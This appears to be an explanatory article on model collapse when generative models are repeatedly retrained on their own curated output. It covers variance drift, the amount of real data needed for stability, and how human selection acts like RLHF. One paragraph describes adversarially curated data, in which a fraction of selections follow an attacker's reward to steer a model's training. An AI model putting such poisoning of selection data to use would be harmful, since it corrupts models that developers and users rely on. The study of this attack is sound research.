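# Repeated retraining of generative models on curated data, with and without an adversary

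## What is a retraining loop, and why does it drift?

A generative model is a program that learns a probability distribution from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and draws new examples from it. Developers once got those examples almost entirely from people and cameras, but a growing share now comes from earlier generative models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that LAION-5B, a web-scraped dataset used to train the image model Stable Diffusion, contains pictures made by four older image generators.

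A retraining loop is a sequence of rounds in which each model trains wholly or partly on the previous model's output. Many papers call it a self-consuming loop. The model's output distribution after t rounds, written p_t, describes which outputs the model can produce and how often it produces them. p_t moves away from where it started even when nobody chooses among the outputs or interferes.

### One round, step by step

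Each round of retraining has four steps. Someone generates a batch of outputs from the current model, and someone selects which ones to keep. The developer then mixes the selected outputs with any other available data and trains the next model on the mixture.

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, carries out the first two steps in public. A user types a prompt into a public channel on the chat platform Discord, gets four images back, and can ask for a larger version of one of them, which Midjourney calls upscaling. For *JourneyDB*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded the channel's public history and collected 4,692,751 images with their prompts. According to Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, the dataset includes only upscaled images, so a user picked each one from a set of four.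 An extra test set used a different selection rule. Sun and colleagues generated 3,200 images with each of 22 other models, and 60 annotators removed those that did not fit their prompts, leaving 45,803 of about 70,400. Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB to test how well models understand generated images, and the loop closes only if someone trains a generator on it.

Ferbach and colleagues turn the upscaling click into a formula. Every output x has a reward r(x), a number for how strongly the selector favours it; a user who likes bright pictures might give a sunset 1 and a fog bank 0. The selector sees K independent draws from p_t and picks candidate x_k with probability

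e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K)].

With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the sunset beats the fog bank 73% of the time. With K = 4, the sunset beats three fog banks 48% of the time. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. The rule allows a less-liked image to win sometimes, but it assumes that one reward function describes every selector, which is never exactly true of real users.

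Selection multiplies each output's probability by H(x), the selection multiplier. Suppose a model produces sunsets and fog banks equally often and K = 2. Then H is about 1.23 for sunsets and 0.77 for fog banks, and the curated set is 62% sunsets. H cannot exceed K, because an output cannot be selected more often than it appears among the K candidates.

Next comes the mixing. Let η be the synthetic share, the fraction of the round's training data that models generated. The rest comes from a fixed reference distribution p_ref, usually real data or the first model's output. A developer with 3,000 generated images and 1,000 photographs has η = 0.75. Training then looks for the distribution that makes this mixture most probable. If data is unlimited and the model can represent any distribution at all, the result is the mixture itself:

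p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p_t(x) H(x).

Most theoretical work on curated loops uses this equation or a variant. Setting η = 0 gives ordinary training on reference data, and η = 1 removes the reference data.

How the developer handles old data matters as much as η. In the replace regime, each model trains only on output from the model before it, and the developer discards all earlier data. In the mixing regime, the developer includes real data in every round. Alemohammad and colleagues distinguish between reusing the same photographs each time and collecting new ones. In the accumulating regime, the developer keeps everything. If each round adds a synthetic batch as large as the original dataset, the tenth model's training data is 90% synthetic but still includes all the original examples.

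Terminology also varies here. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) and *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) use the term "full synthetic data cycle" for a loop in which the developer replaces all the training data.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that many prominent results assume the replace regime, although no developer of large models deletes the whole dataset after each training run. The objection is fair when those results are used as forecasts, but the replace regime is still the best place to start for understanding why a loop drifts at all, because nothing in it counteracts the drift.

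### Drift without any selection

Consider a simple model, a bell curve (a Gaussian) with some mean and variance. We draw n numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to those numbers, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. This loop uses no reward, and no real data after the first round.

The maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the curve under which the sample is most probable, has the sample average as its mean and the average squared distance from that sample average as its variance. This variance comes out slightly too small. The sample average lies in the middle of the very numbers it summarises, so it is closer to them than the true mean is. The shortfall is one part in n on average:

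E[σ²_{t+1}] = (1 − 1/n) E[σ²_t], and so E[σ²_t] = (1 − 1/n)^t σ²_0.

With n = 100, the variance is multiplied by 0.99 each round, so about 37% of it is left after 100 rounds. After the same number of rounds, less than 0.003% is left with n = 10, and about 99% with n = 10,000.

The standard correction to the variance estimator, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the average variance exactly at its starting value but does not stop the drift. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that with the corrected estimator and a fixed sample size, the variance still goes to zero with probability 1.

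Both facts hold because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. The factors average 1, but a factor of 1.2 followed by one of 0.8 leaves 0.96 of the original variance. Most runs therefore lose variance, while a few end up with enormous variance and keep the average from falling. With n = 100, the median run of the corrected loop keeps roughly 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. Without the correction, the median run keeps only about 13%, well below the average of 37%.

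How fast this happens depends on the sample size n. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) showed that the expected standard deviation falls at least geometrically, by a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gave an explicit bound on the probability that the variance still exceeds ε² after k rounds, which falls roughly as (1/ε)e^(−k/4n). The number of rounds to collapse therefore grows roughly in proportion to n. The same paper simulated 25 runs from the same starting curve with n = 100. The standard deviation went to zero in every run, but the means ended up in different places. Each round moves the mean by a random step of variance σ²_t/n, so the mean keeps drifting until the variance reaches zero.

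The same thing happens with words or categories. Suppose we toss a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After 100 tosses, we make a new coin whose probability of heads is the share we observed, and repeat. Once a batch contains no heads, no later coin can land heads. Every run ends with a coin that always lands on the same side, which is tails in 80% of runs. Suresh and colleagues proved that a word occurring m times in the original corpus survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/k). A word that occurs 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds, while the guarantee for a word that occurs once is only 1%.

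In principle, a developer could avoid this drift by generating more data each round. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat the loop as a random walk whose step size depends on the sample size. When the task is to estimate the mean of a bell curve with known variance 1, the expected squared error after T rounds is 1/n + 1/n_1 + … + 1/n_{T−1}, where n_t is the size of the t-th synthetic sample. If the sample size is constant, this sum grows without limit. Doubling the sample every round keeps it below 2/n, twice the error of the first model. But the sample must grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded, and thirty doublings multiply it by about a billion.

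### Three sources of error

All the drift described so far comes from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and consider it the main one of three causes of collapse.

One source of error is limited model capacity. If the real data has two humps and the model is a single bell curve, no amount of data will make it fit. On its own, this error arises only in the first round, because the second model trains on output from a single bell curve, which it can represent perfectly.

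The other source of error is imperfect training, where the optimiser stops before reaching the best solution or the training objective favours some solutions over others. This error can push the model in the same direction every round. In a likely example, Alemohammad and colleagues saw faint cross-hatching grow stronger with every generation of a face generator, and they suspect the network's architecture causes it. Larger samples do not remove this systematic error. Xu and colleagues found that the sample size has to grow even faster when the fitting procedure is substantially biased.

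Bertrand and colleagues use a coarser split, into statistical error and function approximation error. They set the statistical error to zero to isolate the function approximation error, and from there prove that the loop stays stable with enough real data and a good enough first model.

How a model generates its output also matters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that common settings for text generation, such as a low temperature (which makes likely words likelier), remove rare words from the generated corpus before any training happens. These settings in effect select the data, even though nobody has looked at the text.

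### The early experiments

Two studies made the subject widely known. Both used models that were small even then.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. This lowered its perplexity, which is low when a model predicts real text well, from 115 to 34. They then gave the model blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the original text, had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation on these continuations. They ran each experiment five times. When they kept no original data, performance fell. The paper gives the change as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the loss was minor. Later generations wrote more text to which the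 first model gave a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Two features of this design make the results harder to interpret. The prompts came from real text in every round, so the loop was never fully closed. The experiment also generated text with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations, so the drift reflects both finite sampling and a bias toward probable text.

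Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models from scratch in each generation, using StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. In the replace regime, each later model trained on a synthetic set of the same size. They tracked precision (how realistic the images are), recall (how much of the real variety the model covers) and FID (a distance between generated and real images). With plain sampling, FID rose while precision and recall fell, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. When the sampler favoured typical images, which is a form of selection, precision rose but recall fell faster.

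Keeping all the real face images in the training data every round slowed the decline but did not stop it. When each round included fresh real data, the digit model's quality settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was.

### What counts as collapse

The two studies use different definitions of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, where the model loses the rare parts of the distribution, from late collapse, where the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has very low variance. Alemohammad and colleagues define Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD) as growth in the expected distance between the model and the real data as t increases.

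Most of the later theorems use one of two measures of distance between distributions. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.4. The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over draws from P, of the natural logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. The order matters: the KL divergence of the fair coin from the loaded one is 0.51, while that of the loaded coin from the fair one is 0.37. KL divergence is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P can produce. If a model loses a one-in-a-million word, its total variation distance from the real data hardly changes, but the KL divergence of the real data from the model becomes infinite.

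Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse in use:

- a catastrophic rise in the model's error on real data
- any rise in that error at all
- error that grows without bound over the rounds
- variance that shrinks to zero
- a change in how performance improves with more data
- the loss or blurring of whole clusters of real data
- the loss of rare data
- the appearance of outputs that the real distribution would not contain

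The same graph can count as collapse under one of these definitions and not under another. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that in the face experiment that kept all the real photographs, FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues later concluded from the same figure that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

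Even for a bell curve, the average error can give a misleading picture of a typical run. Xu and colleagues analysed the case where the mean is known and only the variance is estimated. The expected squared error of the variance after T rounds is [(1 + 2/n)^T − 1]σ⁴, which goes to infinity, yet the probability that the variance is below any given threshold goes to 1. In almost every run the variance shrinks towards zero, and the average error grows because of the few runs where the variance becomes very large. The second result is more useful to a developer, who sees only one run. As late as December 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) noted that the field had no general definition of collapse.

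In a curated loop, the most important distinction is between loss of quality and loss of diversity, because selection can improve quality while destroying diversity.

### Notation across papers

Like the definitions, the symbols vary between papers. Setting λ = 1 means half synthetic data in Bertrand and colleagues, entirely synthetic data in Xie and Hu, and sampling without bias in Alemohammad and colleagues. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), α = 0 means purely synthetic retraining, whereas Shumailov's α is the share of training data that comes from the newest model.

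To model an adversary, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a fraction φ of the selections follow the attacker's reward r̃, while the rest follow r. If one selection in ten comes from an attacker with opposite preferences, the chance that the sunset is chosen over the fog bank drops from 73% to 68%.

| Work | Symbol | Meaning there | Conversion |
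|---|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues | λ | weight of curated output relative to reference data | η = λ/(1+λ) |
| Bertrand and colleagues | λ | amount of synthetic data relative to real data | η = λ/(1+λ) |
| Wei and Zhang | λ | weight of curated output relative to real data | η = λ/(1+λ) |
| Xie and Hu | λ_t | synthetic share in round t | η = λ_t |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | λ | sampling bias (1 = none) | none; η = n_s/(n_r + n_s), from the synthetic and real sample sizes |
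| Shumailov and colleagues | α_i | share of the newest model's output | η = α_i if the rest is original data |
| *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* | α | reference share | η = 1 − α |
| *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* | α_i | real-data share | η = 1 − α_i |

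## How much real data keeps an uncurated loop stable?

Mixing in real data reduces the error that one model passes on to the next. Suppose the current model overestimates the mean of a bell curve by e, and the developer trains the next model on a mixture with synthetic share η. The real data has the right mean, so the mixture's mean is off by only ηe. With unlimited data, the error is multiplied by η every round, so any fixed real share above zero drives it toward zero in the long run. With limited data, each round also adds sampling noise, and where the loop settles depends on how much data the developer collects, how much of it is real, and whether the developer keeps old data. Nobody selects among the outputs in any of the loops below.

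### Stability near the best model

Bertrand and colleagues proved a stability theorem for models far more general than a bell curve. They describe a model by its parameters θ and write θ* for the parameters that make the real data most probable. A model at θ* stays there. The real data does not push the parameters in any direction, and neither does the model's own output, because the parameters that best explain a model's output are its own. But training never ends exactly at θ*, so the theorem concerns a model that starts a small distance away. With unlimited data, its parameters return to θ* if

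λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2,

where λ is the amount of synthetic data relative to real data. The other constants describe the model and the data:

- ε is the Wasserstein distance between the best model's output and the real data. This is roughly how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It measures what the model cannot represent, however long it trains.
- α is a lower bound on how sharply the fit to the real data worsens as the parameters move away from θ*.
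- L limits how much this sharpness can differ between two nearby data points. The product Lε therefore limits how differently real data and the best model's output respond to a change in the parameters.

Even if the model can represent the data perfectly (ε = 0), the condition requires λ < 1/2, meaning that less than one third of the training data can be synthetic.

That ceiling is an artifact of the proof. Ferbach and colleagues showed that the loop also converges if Lε < α and λ < α/(2Lε). When Lε is a tenth of α, Bertrand's condition allows a synthetic share of up to 31%, and Ferbach's allows 83%. When Lε is a hundredth of α, Ferbach's allows 98%. Both proofs divide by a lower bound on the total curvature of the training objective near θ*. To get this bound, Bertrand and colleagues assume the worst case and subtract the synthetic data's contribution, while Ferbach and colleagues use the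 fact that the contribution is positive when Lε < α. When ε = 0, the distance to θ* under Ferbach's rate shrinks by a factor of λ/(1+λ) per round, which equals η, as in the bell-curve argument.

Both conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and both hold only for models that start close enough to θ*. Their constants are hard to measure for a neural network, so a developer can't use either condition to calculate how much real data to include.

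For finite datasets, Bertrand and colleagues proved that the model stays within a distance of θ* that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The bound grows with the number of rounds, but only as the square root of a logarithm, and it holds even if the real data is the same in every round. This is consistent with the face experiment in which Alemohammad and colleagues kept all the photographs and still saw quality fall, because the theorem only limits how far quality can fall, and in that experiment the FID did level off.

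Bertrand and colleagues tested the theorem by fine-tuning diffusion models on all the real images plus a varying amount of generated ones. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs, their EDM model stayed stable at every λ up to 1. On 70,000 faces it was stable only below λ = 0.5, and at λ = 1 its FID appeared to diverge. Given Ferbach's extension and the CIFAR-10 result, the match between the threshold on faces and the 1/2 in the theorem is more likely a coincidence than confirmation of the theorem's bound.

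### Keeping old data or discarding it

Many developers do not control the ratio of real to generated data. If they let the data accumulate, the real share falls every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that error stays bounded when batches accumulate but grows without limit when each batch replaces the last.

The bell curve with known variance shows why. When batches of equal size replace each other, every round adds as much squared error in the mean as the first, as in Xu and colleagues' formula. If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/t of the pool in round t. Its noise moves the overall mean by 1/t as much, which adds only 1/t² as much squared error. The total is

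1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first model, no matter how many rounds follow. After 100 rounds the pool is 99% synthetic, but most of the synthetic data came from models that were still close to the original. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the argument to a wider family of statistical models.

Accumulating data stops the error from growing but does not reduce it. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) proved a general result that explains why. Suppose the loss is convex and a second dataset depends on the real world only through the first, as generated data does. Then for any method of training on the second dataset, some method of training on the first does at least as well on average. This still holds when the original examples are kept in the pool, because repeating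 them adds no new information about the world.

### Strong model collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, however, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Their theorem is about linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d features by giving each feature a weight. The real labels follow one set of weights and the synthetic labels follow a slightly different set. The average squared gap between the two kinds of label, c², measures how bad the synthetic data is. A model trained on the pool ends up with weights in between, shifted a fraction η of the way towards the wrong ones. With n examples and label noise of variance σ², its error on real data is approximately

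σ²d/n + η²c².

More data reduces the first term but not the second, which sets a floor of c²/10,000 at η = 1%. That is small, but a model trained only on real data eventually gets below it. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, since the best weight for them goes to zero as the dataset grows.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and imitations written by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Even moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the language experiment did not reach that point. Networks trained on handwritten digits did reach a plateau. The stories used as real data also came from a language model, Mixtral, so the experiment compares two grades of synthetic text.

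The theorem assumes that the synthetic source never gets better, but in a loop each new model replaces the source. Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed this case and found that the floor disappears. The error approaches σ²d/n divided by 1 − η², so with half synthetic data it is a third higher than with n real examples, and it again falls as n grows. They still advised against the method, partly because in their experiment it did worse than training on the real half of the data alone. By their formula, training on the real half should do worse, because halving the number of examples doubles the error. The discrepancy probably arises because the formula requires fresh real data in every round. The synthetic half then carries information from real examples in earlier rounds, whereas in a loop that reuses the same real examples it only adds noise.

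Much of the disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is therefore about how to define collapse. In an accumulating loop with no new real data, the error stays near 1.64 times that of the first model however large the pool becomes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't count this as collapse because the error is bounded, but it meets the standard of Dohmatob and colleagues because adding more data no longer helps.

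### Fresh real data in every round

Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the study of fresh real data to future work, and three papers from 2026 address it. In all three, the developer does not need to know which examples are real.

Bakshi and Chakraborty study a very small language model, a list of probabilities for the next word after one fixed context. They build on Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, who showed that this kind of model always collapses on purely synthetic data and that otherwise the amount of synthetic data needs careful choice. In round t the developer draws n_t words from a mixture of real text and the previous model's output, sets the new probabilities to the observed frequencies, and discards the old data. Let R_t be the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Then

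R_t = (n_0/n_t) R_0 + (1 − 1/n_t) η_t² R_{t−1}.

The first term is the error that n_t real words would give. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, which the real data shrinks by a factor of η_t². Because the formula is exact, we can use it to calculate how much real data is enough for this model. If the synthetic share is constant and the sample size is large and constant, the error settles at R_0/(1 − η²). Keeping it within twice the first model's error takes at least 29% real data, and keeping it within 10% of the first model's error takes about 70%. With no real data, the error rises to that of a model that always produces the same word.

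A loop that uses the same number of samples every round never produces a better model than its first. If the number of samples grows without limit, the error goes to zero for any fixed share of real data. The error can go to zero even if the real share shrinks to zero, as long as the real shares add up to infinity over the rounds and the values 1/n_t have a finite sum, where n_t is the number of samples in round t. For example, a real share of 1/t works if the number of samples grows as t², and the number of real samples per round then still grows in proportion to t.

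Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia film plots, starting with 1,000 plots. Its perplexity on unseen plots rose steeply when later rounds used only generated plots, but not much when the data accumulated across rounds. Two more loops added fresh plots, one at a constant share and one at a falling share. The paper gives the constant share as both 25% and 75% and contradicts itself about which loop improved, so this test adds little to the theorem.

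Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, keep all the old data. Their model is a bell curve in several dimensions with unknown mean and covariance. It starts from n_r real samples, and each round adds a batch drawn partly from the real distribution and partly from the current model. The next model is a fit to the whole pool. They proved that the fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if

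Σ (1 − η_t) · (size of batch t) / (size of the pool after batch t) = ∞.

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is both new and real. In expectation, the error in the mean shrinks by that fraction each round, so the starting error disappears only if the fractions add up to infinity.

Any constant real share passes the test. With batches of equal size, the new batch makes up about 1/t of the pool, so the sum behaves like Σ(1 − η_t)/t. A real share that falls as 1/ln t also passes, but one that falls as 1/√t does not. The 1/√t share fails even though it adds an unlimited number of real samples over time, because the model's errors fill the pool faster.

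A loop that passes the test can still converge very slowly. For a constant synthetic share η and a pool of N samples, the squared error in the mean falls as 1/N when η is below one half, the same rate as with purely real data up to a constant factor. It falls as (ln N)/N when η is one half, and as N^(−2(1−η)) when η is higher. With 20 initial samples and batches of 10, the error also rises at first if η is above about 0.65. At η = 0.9 it rises by 25% before falling.

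The two theorems put a very different price on synthetic data:

| Synthetic share η | Old data discarded, constant large samples: final squared error (first model = 1) | Old data kept: growth of the pool that halves the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 | 2 times |
| 50% | 1.33 | slightly more than 2 times |
| 75% | 2.29 | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 | 32 times |
| 99% | 50 | about 10^15 times |

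Turgeman and Tirer then trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, starting with 5,000 photographs and adding 5,000 images in each of eight further rounds. The first model had an FID of 33.8. FID fell to 9.7 when all the added images were real and to 13.5 when 25% of each batch was synthetic, but stayed above 27 when 75% was synthetic. With purely synthetic batches, it rose to 39.7 by smaller and smaller steps. Discarding the synthetic images would have lowered FID by about 3 points in the 25% loop and by more than 13 in the 75% loop. The order of the results agrees with the theory, but each loop ran only once, and in the 75% loop each later model started from the previous one, while the other loops trained every model from scratch.

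### Beyond bell curves

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, drop the assumption that the data follows a bell curve or any other specific shape. In their setting, which they call contaminated recursive training, every round adds a fixed number of fresh real samples and a fixed number of generated ones to the pool. They assume that the training method, given n independent real samples, gets within a distance of order n^(−p) of the true distribution. A larger p means a faster learner, and many simple estimators have p = 1/2. The distance must satisfy a convexity condition, which total variation and Wasserstein distance do. After t rounds, the model's distance from the truth is then at most of order

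t^(−min(p, 1−η)),

with an extra factor of log t when p equals 1 − η.

Either the learner or the share of real data can therefore limit the convergence rate. If the real share is above p, contamination raises the error by only a constant factor. A slow learner with p = 0.1 keeps its normal rate with 20% real data, while a learner with p = 1/2 needs more than 50%. Slow learners tolerate more synthetic data only because they gain so little from each extra example that the synthetic data isn't what limits them.

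In one step of the proof, Wang and colleagues treat the pool as an independent sample from its average distribution. This step is weak because their assumption covers only independent samples, while each synthetic batch depends on the earlier ones. At p = 1/2, however, squaring their rate gives the rate that Turgeman and Tirer derived exactly for the mean of a bell curve, so the result is probably right at least in that case. The theorem does not directly cover training methods based on likelihood or KL divergence, including the usual way of training language models.

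Wang and colleagues also consider biased real data. If the bias never changes, the loop converges to the biased distribution. If the bias in round t shrinks as t^(−q), the exponent becomes the smallest of p, q and 1 − η. Early bias fades if later data is less biased, even though the biased samples and everything generated from them stay in the pool.

In simulations with a two-humped distribution, 50 real samples per round and 2,000 rounds, the measured rates broadly matched the predictions. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained GPT model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on blocks of Wikipedia text. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to nothing and its perplexity on unseen text rose. With 10% real text, its output stayed varied and its perplexity kept falling. This is encouraging but isn't quite a test of the theorem, because each round trained only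 on its new mixture, and earlier data affected the model only through the weights carried over from the previous round.

### Which disagreements remain

Bakshi and Chakraborty list a real share of 1/√t as falling slowly enough, while Turgeman and Tirer list it as falling too fast. Both are right, because one loop discards old data and the other keeps it. Larger batches alone do not explain the difference. If the batches grow as t² but the developer keeps everything, the newest batch is still only about 3/t of the pool, and Turgeman and Tirer's sum stays finite. Bakshi and Chakraborty saw the same effect in simulations with accumulated data and a real share of 1/t, where the error did not go to zero even when the batches grew as t³.

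Keeping all the old data protects the loop from runaway error when no fresh real data arrives. But if fresh real data does arrive and the sample size grows quickly, discarding old data helps because it removes the mistakes of early models.

The neural-network results conflict more seriously with the theorems. According to the 2026 theorems, a loop with any fixed real share should keep improving as its data grows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, FID stopped improving at some point when the synthetic share was high. Turgeman and Tirer suspect that their simple training recipe and small model caused this plateau. They may be right, but a plateau would also occur if the model made the same error every round. Suppose each training run shifts the mean of a bell curve by a fixed amount b. The next model's error is then η times the old error plus b, where η is the synthetic share, so the error settles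 at b/(1 − η). This limit is 2b when half the data is synthetic and 10b when 90% is, and larger samples do not reduce it.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this reading. It analyzes diffusion models that receive a fixed share of fresh real data each round and identifies four sources of error. The error from cutting the diffusion process short is enough by itself to move the model progressively away from the data. The theorems in which any positive share of real data is enough for stability leave out errors of this kind. Bertrand et al. and Ferbach et al. account for part of the problem through ε, but they measure stability around the best model, which may be some way from the data.

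Nobody has found the exact minimum share of real data for realistic models. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the minimum ratio of human to synthetic data as an open question. It notes that an earlier lower bound can fail to rule out any ratio when a distribution has very many categories, such as the vocabulary of a language model, because the bound relies on straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. The paper derives new guarantees using a distance suited to probabilities, and the required ratio differs from what the earlier bound implied.

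## What does repeated human selection do to a model?

If data is unlimited and training is perfect, a model retrained without selection or reference data stays the same, because each version reproduces the one before it. But when people choose which outputs enter the next training set, the model changes every round, always in the same direction, even if training is perfect. In the simplest case, η = 1, the developer trains only on selected output. Ferbach and colleagues worked out what the model becomes after many rounds of this.

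### The selection multiplier

Let w(x) = e^r(x) be the selection weight of output x, which sets its chances among the selector's K candidates.

To find how often x enters the training set, start with the first of the K positions. The first draw is x with probability p_t(x). The selector then picks it with probability w(x) divided by the total weight of all K candidates. That total depends on the other K − 1 draws, so we average over them. Since x could equally well have been in any of the K positions, we multiply by K:

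p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x), where H(x) = E[ K·w(x) / (w(x) + w(x_2) + … + w(x_K)) ].

A perfect learner reproduces the selected data, so training leaves this result unchanged.

The multiplier H rises with the reward of x and also depends on the model's other outputs. It is high for a good output when the others are weak, and it falls towards 1 as more of the model's outputs become equally good.

Suppose a model produces only two kinds of output, A and B. A has weight 2 and B has weight 1, so a selector who sees one of each picks A two times in three. A starts at 10%. With K = 2, the rival of a given A is another A 10% of the time, and the given one wins half of those contests. The rest of the time the rival is a B, and A wins two thirds of those. Therefore

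H(A) = 2 × (0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 2/3) = 1.3,

and A's share rises from 10% to 13%. More generally, a share of a becomes a + a(1 − a)/3 in the next round. Selection acts only through mixed pairs, because choosing between two As or two Bs changes nothing. Mixed pairs are most common when A and B are equally frequent, so A grows slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end.

### Many candidates and the link to RLHF

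When K is large, the average weight of the candidates is almost certain to be close to the average weight over the whole model. Lemma 2.1 of Ferbach and colleagues gives the limit:

H(x) → e^r(x) / E[e^r], with the average taken over p_t.

The denominator is the same for every output, so the odds between two outputs change by the ratio of their weights. In the example, the odds of A double each round, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9. The exact update gives these shares for A:

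| Candidates per choice | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 34% | 73% |
| 4 | 15% | 57% | 95% |
| very many | 18% | 78% | 99% |

With the four candidates that Midjourney offers, the share of A after ten rounds is already close to the limit for infinitely many candidates. With pairs, the odds of A grow by a third per round while A is rare and by almost half once it is common, so a round of pairwise choices moves the model about half as far as a round with many candidates.

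If we apply the large-K update t times, the weights multiply:

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^{t·r(x)}.

This formula also describes the outcome of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting language models to people's preferences. In RLHF, the developer collects human comparisons between outputs and trains a reward model to predict them. The developer then looks for the distribution π that maximises

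E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ p_0),

where the KL penalty, with strength β, keeps π close to the starting model p_0. At the best π, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective. This means that r(x) − β ln(π(x)/p_0(x)) has the same value for every output, so π(x) is proportional to p_0(x)·e^{r(x)/β}. Setting β = 1/t gives the retraining formula.

In the large-K limit, ten rounds of ordinary training on selected outputs are therefore equivalent to one RLHF run with a penalty of 0.1. But the developer of the loop never fits a reward model or sees the rejected candidates. Someone who scrapes upscaled images from a website and trains on them is optimising for the preferences of that website's users, perhaps without knowing it. The developer also has less control than in RLHF, where they choose the penalty β, because the loop's effective penalty shrinks with every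 round.

The preferences belong to whoever did the selecting. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, which contain generated images that a reward model filtered. That model learned from human ratings in the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset. According to its documentation, the raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies.

### Where the loop ends

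Consider two candidates with weights w_1 and w_2. Picking one at random gives an average weight of (w_1 + w_2)/2. The choice rule gives (w_1² + w_2²)/(w_1 + w_2), which is higher by

(w_1 − w_2)² / (2(w_1 + w_2)).

Selection gains nothing from equally good candidates and more from candidates that are further apart. Lemma 2.2 of Ferbach and colleagues extends this to K candidates and averages over all the sets that a selector might see:

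E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[e^r] / e^{r*}.

Here r* is the smallest upper bound on the reward of anything the first model produces. Several inequality signs in the printed proof are reversed, but the argument holds. In the two-output example with K = 2, the average weight starts at 1.1 with variance 0.09. The lemma guarantees an average of at least 1.1225 after one round, and the true value is 1.13.

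The lemma concerns e^r rather than r itself, but the proof also shows that the share of outputs above any given reward never falls, so the average reward rises too.

The average weight can't exceed e^{r*}, so its total gain over all rounds is finite. Each gain is at least a fixed fraction of that round's variance, so the variances also have a finite total and must shrink to zero. The average must also approach e^{r*}, because the share of near-best outputs never falls, and if the average stayed lower, the mix of near-best and worse outputs would still have some variance.

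A model therefore stays the same under selection only if all its outputs have the same reward. Even a perfect model of the real data changes once selectors prefer some of its outputs to others.

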